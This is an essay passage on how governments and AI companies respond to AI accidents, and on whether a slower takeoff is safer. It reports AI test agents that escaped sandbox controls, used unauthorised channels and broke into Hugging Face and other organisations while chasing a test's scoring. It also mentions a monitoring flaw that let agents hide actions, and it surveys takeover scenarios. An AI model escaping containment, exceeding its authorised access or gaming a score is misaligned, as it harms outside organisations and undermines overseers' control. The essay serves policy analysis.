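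In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that governments would respond sensibly to an AI accident. His main example was the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed millions of people and shown how much damage a new virus can do. Governments still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

His example has become slightly weaker since then. In May 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. But the order came five years after the pandemic began and covered only federally funded research. A response that slow would be little help against a technology that changes greatly within a year.

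### What turns an accident into policy

Political scientists have studied this question through research on "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, explain that such an event can reveal a danger, mobilise people who want something done about it, and create an opportunity for policy change. They add that not every event has this effect.

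*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Their further effects depended on the event and on who was already organised around the issue, because some groups try to widen the debate after a disaster and others try to contain it. An incident can therefore get a lot of attention without changing any rules.

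The Exxon Valdez oil spill did change government policy. The tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. According to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year legislative deadlock. Anyone could see the oil on television, and one company was plainly responsible. Lawmakers had also already worked through the main proposals during the deadlock.

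COVID-19 lacked most of these advantages. It lasted for years, people still disagree about its origin, and governments had to treat the sick before they could think about laboratories. A short accident with an obvious cause might have more effect, even if it did far less harm. Soares's example of COVID-19 is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

Companies can respond more easily than governments because they don't need to win a vote, but they can also reverse their response at any time.

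### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

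The agents do not seem to have intended damage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym, and that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent had behaved rather cautiously. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, they were pursuing a measurable goal in a way nobody intended, the kind of failure Christiano described.

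The behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The company wasn't relying on those guardrails in the environment where it tested its models' hacking skills.

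OpenAI asked the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to 7 to 13 July. The 91-page analysis explains how the agents worked together, but it couldn't establish why people didn't act on the earlier signs in May and June.

Other developers soon reported similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the first in April. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* lists Google and Meta among the companies that since July have reported models doing unplanned or forbidden things during tests. Some models got onto the internet and intruded on websites, so far without serious consequences.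 By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These incidents have only some of the features of a focusing event. Nobody disputes who was responsible, and four companies reported similar problems within months, which makes it hard to blame one careless laboratory. But nobody died, there was nothing to film, and most of the victims were other organisations. The summer of 2026 could become an example of Christiano's worry that people will contain small failures without ever committing the resources for a thorough solution.

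### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI responded first, announcing on 18 August that it had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks, though the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

A similar but smaller incident followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet.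 OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

This is close to what Garfinkel hoped for. A failure in a system that people could still switch off led them to look for related failures, and they found some. But the September escape shows that the August repairs were incomplete, and outsiders can't yet say whether the later repairs were better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

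In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is better evidence of a change of course than a short break in training, since the company gave up a product it had planned to sell, at least for a while. However, it continued to sell GPT-6 Astra.

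Safety may not have been the only reason for OpenAI's September pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company gives up less by slowing research when its customers need the computers. But Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, said in November that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026).

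On 30 November, Anthropic announced its own slowdown, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay. He plans to review it in January and extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. Meanwhile, the company is moving technical staff to security and alignment.

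These delays are all short compared with the pace of progress. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 7% in 11 days and about 30% in six weeks. The delays could have held back progress by at most that much, because a company that delays one training run can continue with other research. They are useful mainly because people make repairs during them.

### Pledges, an accord and a hotline

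In September the two companies also began to talk about slowing down together. Siddiqui reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarises the steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
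2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks cooperation with China on AI safety, while keeping its limits on exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. This is a small example of one company's restraint leading to another's. The first step was the easiest of the three, because evaluators can work inside a company without slowing it down. The second and third steps depend on governments.

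The American government took a milder approach on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement in which the companies voluntarily commit to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire outside auditors. An independent committee of each company's board is supposed to review the audits and make sure problems get fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that nobody can formally enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing".

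Trump has repeatedly rejected broad federal regulation and any general slowdown. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, said that slowing down would not stop America's adversaries from advancing, but that the government would not simply wait for companies to vouch for themselves (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Under its reported charter, the group will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

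The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, does have legal powers and is investigating several AI companies. Lawyers at Baker Botts connect the investigation to the summer's breaches, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If so, that incident can't have prompted it. The European Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, but its powers come from a law that predates all of those incidents.

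In September the White House also announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and further talks between the two governments. The hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

The table sorts the main responses.

| Response | Who acted | Duration | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | One company | Two weeks | No |
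| OpenAI's September training pause | One company | 11 days | No |
| OpenAI's new security and monitoring | One company | Meant to last | No |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One company | Open-ended | No |
| Outside evaluators | Two companies, through matching pledges | Meant to last | No |
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Meant to last | No |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation | One regulator | Until it closes | Yes, under existing law |
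| Super Intelligence Force | One government | 120 days to report | No, it only gives advice |
| Hotline and talks with China | Two governments | Meant to last | No limits on AI |
| Anthropic's training delay | One company | Six weeks, possibly longer | No |

Companies that paused an activity did so alone and mostly for a short time. The joint measures are meant to last longer, but they don't require anyone to stop. No AI agreement is yet joint, lasting and binding like the Montreal Protocol.

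Birkland's work helps explain this. The incidents put AI safety high on the agenda, and organised groups were ready to use them, but no agreed federal bill was waiting for a vote. In November, Amodei was still presenting what he called an "early outline" of legislation, which covered risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control of the general pace. Unusually, two of the companies whose AI agents broke into other organisations are now asking for stricter rules, whereas no oil company led such a campaign after the Exxon Valdez spill. Their support ought to make a law easier to pass, but it also makes some officials suspicious. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out competitors.

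### Anthropic's policy change in February

Five months before the break-in, Anthropic had loosened its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the rules for handling catastrophic risks that it first published in 2023. The 2025 version describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on what anyone else did.

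In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations involving "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

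This commitment is conditional, like those in the race models, and it doesn't cover every case. Suppose Anthropic is level with two rivals, one careful and one careless. Because it is not in the lead and not every competitor is safe, it has not promised to delay. It also hasn't promised to delay if it can't tell how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack this information. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race against a careless or secretive rival, when cutting corners is most tempting.

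Even the first step, deciding whether a model is highly capable, is difficult. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic uses a different baseline, so it can't show whether a model meets that test. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and acknowledges in the July version that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

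Anthropic gives three reasons for the change in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026). The first is that its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the studies finished. The second is that the political climate had turned against regulation. The third is that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was not currently possible.

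In the policy, Anthropic calls the underlying difficulty a "collective action problem". It argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also says this situation "has not yet arisen", so in February the company gave up an unconditional promise because of a dilemma it expected but did not yet face.

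A better argument for the change than the fear of falling behind is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could trigger very expensive precautions or even a pause, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to publish regular reports on its models' risks and acknowledge when they are significant. That may produce more honest information, but readers of the reports can't make the company act on them.

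People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and argued for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression of a firmer promise. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the same change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky is right about the policy's terms, but a promise that a company may withdraw when competition gets harder gives its rivals little assurance.

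In April, Anthropic added that it might pause even where its new policy doesn't require it, and in November it voluntarily delayed training. It hasn't disclosed any such delay under its earlier, stricter policy. A company may therefore be more or less cautious than its written commitments suggest.

### Complacency or coordination failure?

Both complacency and coordination failure can leave a danger uncorrected, but they need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to consider what a company would have done without rivals. If it would still have skipped a cheap precaution, it was complacent, but if it would have taken an expensive one and held back only because of its competitors, the problem is coordination.

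Complacency seems to better explain why OpenAI missed the signs in May and June. Extending existing guardrails to a dangerous kind of test would presumably have been much less disruptive than the pauses that followed. Staff may have become used to agents misbehaving in tests, much as NASA's engineers became used to damaged O-rings. But competition could have contributed if it left people too rushed to investigate. Internal messages from those months would help settle this by showing whether anyone proposed stronger controls and what reason managers gave for refusing.

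The decision to restart training in October is not yet evidence of complacency or coordination failure. OpenAI took the danger seriously enough to stop, found flaws, and says it fixed them. If the fixes work, this is ordinary correction. If outside reviewers show that they don't and the company carries on without much concern, that would be better described as complacency. If its leaders agree that the fixes are inadequate but say they can't risk waiting, it would be a coordination failure.

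Altman and Brockman already describe part of their position in those terms. They said it was hard to decide on precautions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards, and that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind. Anthropic's reasons for its February policy are similar. But leaders who simply want to go fast could easily give the same reasons. A better test would be what they do once their rivals adopt the same precautions. If every leading developer did so and Anthropic still refused longer delays, then competition was not its reason for refusing them before.

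The November delay suggests that acting alone can cost companies less than they fear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, as investors may have been reacting to something else, and Amodei called the delays costly. Critics think the company is still doing too little. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself, while the safety standards it hopes they will copy remain inadequate. Amodei replies in effect that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

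Governments are harder to classify. Kupor's point about adversaries is how a country in a race reasons, and if the White House believes it, the natural remedy is an agreement that both sides can check. The hotline might be a first step towards one. However, fear of China doesn't explain every refusal to regulate. A duty to report security breaches would hardly slow American companies down, so rivalry with China would be a poor excuse if the task force rejects even that. The refusal would suggest complacency, industry pressure, or a sincere belief that existing law is enough. Such a belief would be a disagreement about the evidence rather than complacency or coordination failure.

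So far the record fits neither Soares's view nor the optimists' very well. Companies have reacted faster and sacrificed more than "little change" would suggest. The American government has mostly reacted as Soares would expect, with a voluntary accord and a study. But less than five months passed between the July 2026 break-in and the end of November. Congress took 17 months to act on the Exxon Valdez spill, even though it had been debating the subject for years, and 17 months after the break-in is December 2027.

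Some evidence will come sooner. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also has to decide that month whether to extend its delay. The task force's report is due around the beginning of February. A response that took as long as the Oil Pollution Act might still come too late to affect the AI systems that prompted it.

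## Does a slower takeoff make AI safer?

Many people expect a slow takeoff to be safer than a fast one because it would leave more time for precautions. In September 2026, OpenAI used an 11-day training pause to look for flaws in its own security. If AI progressed more slowly, developers would have time for this kind of work without pausing training, and governments might finish a law before it was out of date. But slow progress also lets more developers reach dangerous capabilities, and people have to live with partly tested technology for longer.

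### Fixing problems as they appear

Shah, one of the more optimistic alignment researchers, said in a 2019 interview that there was roughly a 90% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe even if people who focus on humanity's long-term future did nothing more to prevent one. He expected flawed systems to fail in small ways first, and developers to fix the causes because a catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone. He also expected more capable systems to use concepts that people can understand, which would make them easier to inspect. His biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about how suddenly AI would advance. He thought gradual progress was much more likely than a sudden jump, and accepted that several of his reasons for optimism would be weak if he was wrong.

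The pace matters because fixing flaws takes time. Suppose researchers need a year to understand and fix a serious flaw. If developers train a new generation of AI every two years, researchers can fix the flaw before the next one. If developers train one every four months, they will have built three more generations, possibly with help from the flawed systems, by the time the fix is ready.

Even gradual progress can be too fast for developers to fix some problems in time. For example, every developer might adopt the same alignment method, which might have a deep flaw that appears only in very capable systems. Failures could build up over two years, while the only real remedy, a different method, would take ten years to develop. Shah thought developers might still coordinate well enough to avoid disaster, but he found a bad outcome plausible, which is why his rough estimate was 90% instead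 of 95% or 99%.

Developers could also use each generation of AI to help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that this might work because checking alignment research may be much easier than doing it. The assistant may also need only narrow abilities, and it can be an older model that people already know to be fairly safe. The plan works best if each generation is only slightly more capable than its assistant, so it depends on continuous progress even more than on slow progress. A reader objected that people can judge an AI system's work only while they are at least as capable as it is. If so, AI assistance would be least reliable once systems surpass people, which is when developers would need it most.

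### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to adapt even if AI research speeds up. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A sudden breakthrough speeds up only the invention of a method. Somebody still has to turn the method into a product and persuade people to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change before the product has much effect.

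Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because companies could gain experience on real roads only as fast as they could do so safely.

Caution about safety slows adoption further, sometimes for good reason. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had spotted the problem first.

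Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also protects people from misaligned AI. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. They consider deception by AI an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and during use. People can also limit an AI system's power from outside, for example by restricting its permissions, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a market crash.

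"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then effectively ruled out a collision. More observation could not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way. But a risk that might turn out to be zero can still justify precautions, as the asteroid would have if the measurements had shown it was likely to hit.

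Their main policy is resilience, or improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, or restricting who can obtain powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and because a flaw in one of a few permitted models could affect everyone who relies on it. They acknowledge that making powerful models freely available would help more people defend themselves but could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They therefore prioritize measures that help in either case, such as early-warning systems, mandatory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

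### Does slow adoption keep people safe?

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that they expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would produce superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan summed up society's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

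Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor accept their slow timetable but reject their conclusion. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could have gradual effects, at least at first, without resembling earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* adds that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will be able to do most human work within a few decades. The objection is sound, since gradual disempowerment would also be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrated power and the decline of democracy, and compare these concerns to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, but they think such harms are serious but unlikely to end humanity's prospects.

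Their case also depends on the claim that AI does harm during deployment, not development. The break-in at Hugging Face is a small counterexample, because it happened during a test. Slow adoption by businesses does not prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

Deliberate misuse doesn't have to wait for adoption either, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. An attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Slow adoption may even make misuse more dangerous, because a criminal gang could use a model the day it appears while a hospital spends two years buying and installing better defences.

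The essay acknowledges that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. It proposes investing in their defence, since widely available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones and restrictions can't delay access much longer than that. It compares this with the early internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites until companies improved their software and began paying people to report flaws. Those attacks were expensive but survivable, so defenders could learn from them, but an engineered pandemic might not give them that chance.

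Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the American government has done little to improve resilience, partly because doing so requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. Slow adoption gives society an opportunity, but by their own account governments have so far made poor use of it.

### What a slower takeoff costs

In 2020, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that a slow takeoff seemed safer than a fast one overall, but not unambiguously. Engineers who move in small steps are more likely to catch a problem, and outsiders have more time to control a reckless project. However, many small steps can add up to as much risk as one large leap, and the extra time helps only if institutions notice problems and act on them.

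Plans made today may also be useless by the time people need them. A slow takeoff could bring mass unemployment and political unrest before the most dangerous systems exist. An agency a government sets up now might have lost its budget or public support by then, and methods developed for today's AI might not work on a different kind. The forum contributor suggested that this favours basic research and adaptable people over detailed plans for particular organisations.

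A slow takeoff also gives more developers time to reach each level of capability, and every one of them has to avoid disaster. Suppose each developer that reaches a dangerous level has an independent 3% chance of losing control. The chance that at least one loses control is about 6% with two developers and about 26% with ten. For ten developers to be as safe as two, the extra time would have to cut each one's risk to about 0.6%.

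An aligned AI might not protect people from dangerous ones. For example, a system that respects human independence might refuse to stop someone from building a dangerous rival, and its owners could later alter its goals. It might also have to compete with dangerous systems already in use. If careful design makes an AI system a fifth less capable, that may not matter when its only opponents are people, but it could matter a great deal against unrestrained rivals. In a fast takeoff, the first aligned system might avoid this problem by getting far enough ahead to prevent any rivals. That is the best case for a fast takeoff, though, and if the winner is misaligned, having no rivals makes things worse.

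Slower progress may also reduce the risk from competing systems less than the risk from a single rogue AI, as Sammy Martin argued in the discussion of Critch's production web. Suppose a fast takeoff carries a 20% risk from a single rogue AI and a 10% risk from competing systems, and a slow one carries 2% and 6%. If the risks are independent, the total falls from 28% to about 8%. The share from competing systems rises from a third to three quarters, even though that risk has fallen.

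Martin found no exact precedent for people failing to coordinate for as long as the slow-takeoff scenarios require, but he thought the response to COVID-19 and the years before the Second World War came close.

### Risk per year and risk per transition

A slower takeoff also prolongs any danger that comes just from living with a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call "state risk" in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Once people know how to build nuclear weapons, for example, there is some chance of a nuclear war every year. "Transition risk", by contrast, comes from developing something new, such as an AI system whose effects are immediate and unknown. People face this risk when they take that step, however long they waited.

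The total state risk depends on how long society spends at each level of technology. For transition risk, the effect of speed depends on how sharply the danger per year rises with the pace of development. If

danger per year ∝ (pace)^ζ

then a step takes 1/pace years, so

danger per step ∝ (pace)^(ζ − 1)

Going slower reduces total transition risk if ζ is above 1, doesn't change it if ζ equals 1, and increases it if ζ is below 1. ζ might be above 1 if working faster leaves developers less time to learn from each step before taking the next.

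In an invented example, society has to take ten steps to reach a safe level of technology and faces a state risk of 0.5% a year until it gets there. Each step carries a 2% transition risk if it takes one year. Because ζ is 2, halving the pace of a step halves its transition risk.

| Years per step | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 33.5% | 35% |
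| 1 | 4.9% | 18.3% | 22% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 4.9% | 22% |

Slowing down from one year per step to two almost doubles the state risk and almost halves the transition risk. The total risk falls because the transition risk was larger to begin with. Slowing down again, to four years per step, raises the total risk. If each step carried a 2% risk at any pace, as in the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, slowing from one year to two would add state risk without reducing transition risk, and the total risk would rise from 22% to 26%.

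Stopping forever would remove the transition risk but not the state risk, which at 0.5% a year would accumulate to 50% after about 138 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore reject permanent stagnation as a route to long-term survival. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high".

According to the paper, the safest rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous. A positive rate of growth can still be slower than the current one, as in the table, where the safest pace is one step every two years. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the paper's passage on finite rates but treats the paper as an argument against slowing down in general.

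The 2024 paper also gives a reason to expect growth to improve safety. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Danger may therefore rise at first and later fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an early form of this argument, from 2020, in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous years.

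In one simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's danger at about 0.1% a year and let it peak around the middle of this century. Humanity then has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause at today's level of danger would lower it by about 0.6 points. If AI posed a separate 10% risk, less than Carlsmith's revised estimate, the pause would make up for this loss by cutting the AI risk to about 9%. So even someone who accepts the model could favour a long pause, provided people used it well.

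The hopeful part of the model assumes a government that weighs safety sensibly against consumption. One commenter on the early work, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, replied that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if AI runs the world and nobody reduces the existential risk, faster growth raises the danger.

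Safety may also depend more on how much time has passed than on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where protection improves at a fixed pace, so that after *t* years the danger per year is the level of technology divided by (1 + *t*)². If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the danger adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Laws and international agreements fit this example when negotiators and voters can't work faster just because AI does.

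AI poses both transition risk and state risk. Switching on the first system that could take over is a transition, and slower progress should make it safer if developers use the time to prepare. The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario are closer to state risk, because more years of disinformation and weak security do more damage. A slower takeoff could make those harms worse unless society repairs the damage as it occurs.

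### Would starting sooner make takeoff slower?

Some people argue that developers should build AI sooner so that takeoff is slower. In 2023, Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", where a timeline is the time until AGI. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* accepts that a long timeline with a slow takeoff would be better still, but argues that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely.

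A pause in AI development could lead to a later jump in capabilities because of the hardware overhang that Bostrom described. If a government bans large training runs for five years while factories keep making chips, developers will have a large stock of unused computing power when the ban ends. Using the chips as they arrive would make progress steadier. A government could also avoid the overhang by limiting chip production. A reader pointed out that this might be easier to coordinate than limits on software, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain in a few countries.

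The argument also depends on the assumption that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and lawmakers can see what they are regulating. One reader guessed, without measurements, that a pause might gain six months now and lose three months later. The pause would then be worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months beforehand. Another reader, also without measurements, thought that a month during takeoff was worth ten earlier ones for alignment research. In that case, the three lost months would be worth 30 earlier months, more than the six gained.

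OpenAI's September pause gives the argument some support, since the company used capable AI agents to find weaknesses that weaker agents might have missed. But developers can't simply choose a slow takeoff. Another reader objected that its speed depends mostly on the technology, while companies mainly control how soon it starts. A company could give up the early years and then find that takeoff is fast anyway. The plan is also supposed to need cooperation from only a few developers, but commercial success can attract more.

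### How researchers have spread the risk over scenarios

Early surveys of AI risk mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was, not what kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012–2014 in which specialists in the philosophy of AI put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 20% and technical AI researchers put it at about 7%. People who thought the subject was silly may not have replied.

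Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked instead what would be to blame if AI did cause an existential catastrophe. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 answered. Participants divided 100% between these possibilities:

- one hostile AI system rapidly takes over the world, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
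- many AI systems that seek influence eventually escape control, as in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*
- people gradually lose influence because AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, as in the first half
- AI contributes to a catastrophic war
- someone deliberately misuses AI outside a war
- something else happens.

As a group, the researchers considered the five named scenarios roughly equally likely. Individuals often thought some scenarios were much more likely than others, but they disagreed about which. So by 2020, specialists in AI risk no longer saw Bostrom's rapid takeover as the obvious way for things to go wrong.

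The survey can't show that slow takeoffs are as dangerous as fast ones. Respondents had to assume a catastrophe had happened, so the percentages are shares of a total risk that the survey didn't measure. Someone who thinks slow progress is very safe could still give the slow scenarios a large share because they think a fast takeoff is unlikely. The respondents also worked mainly at organisations concerned with AI risk, and answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

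In 2023, AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half thought that each of six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. These harms could all build up without a fast takeoff. But a researcher can be very worried about false information without expecting it to end civilisation.
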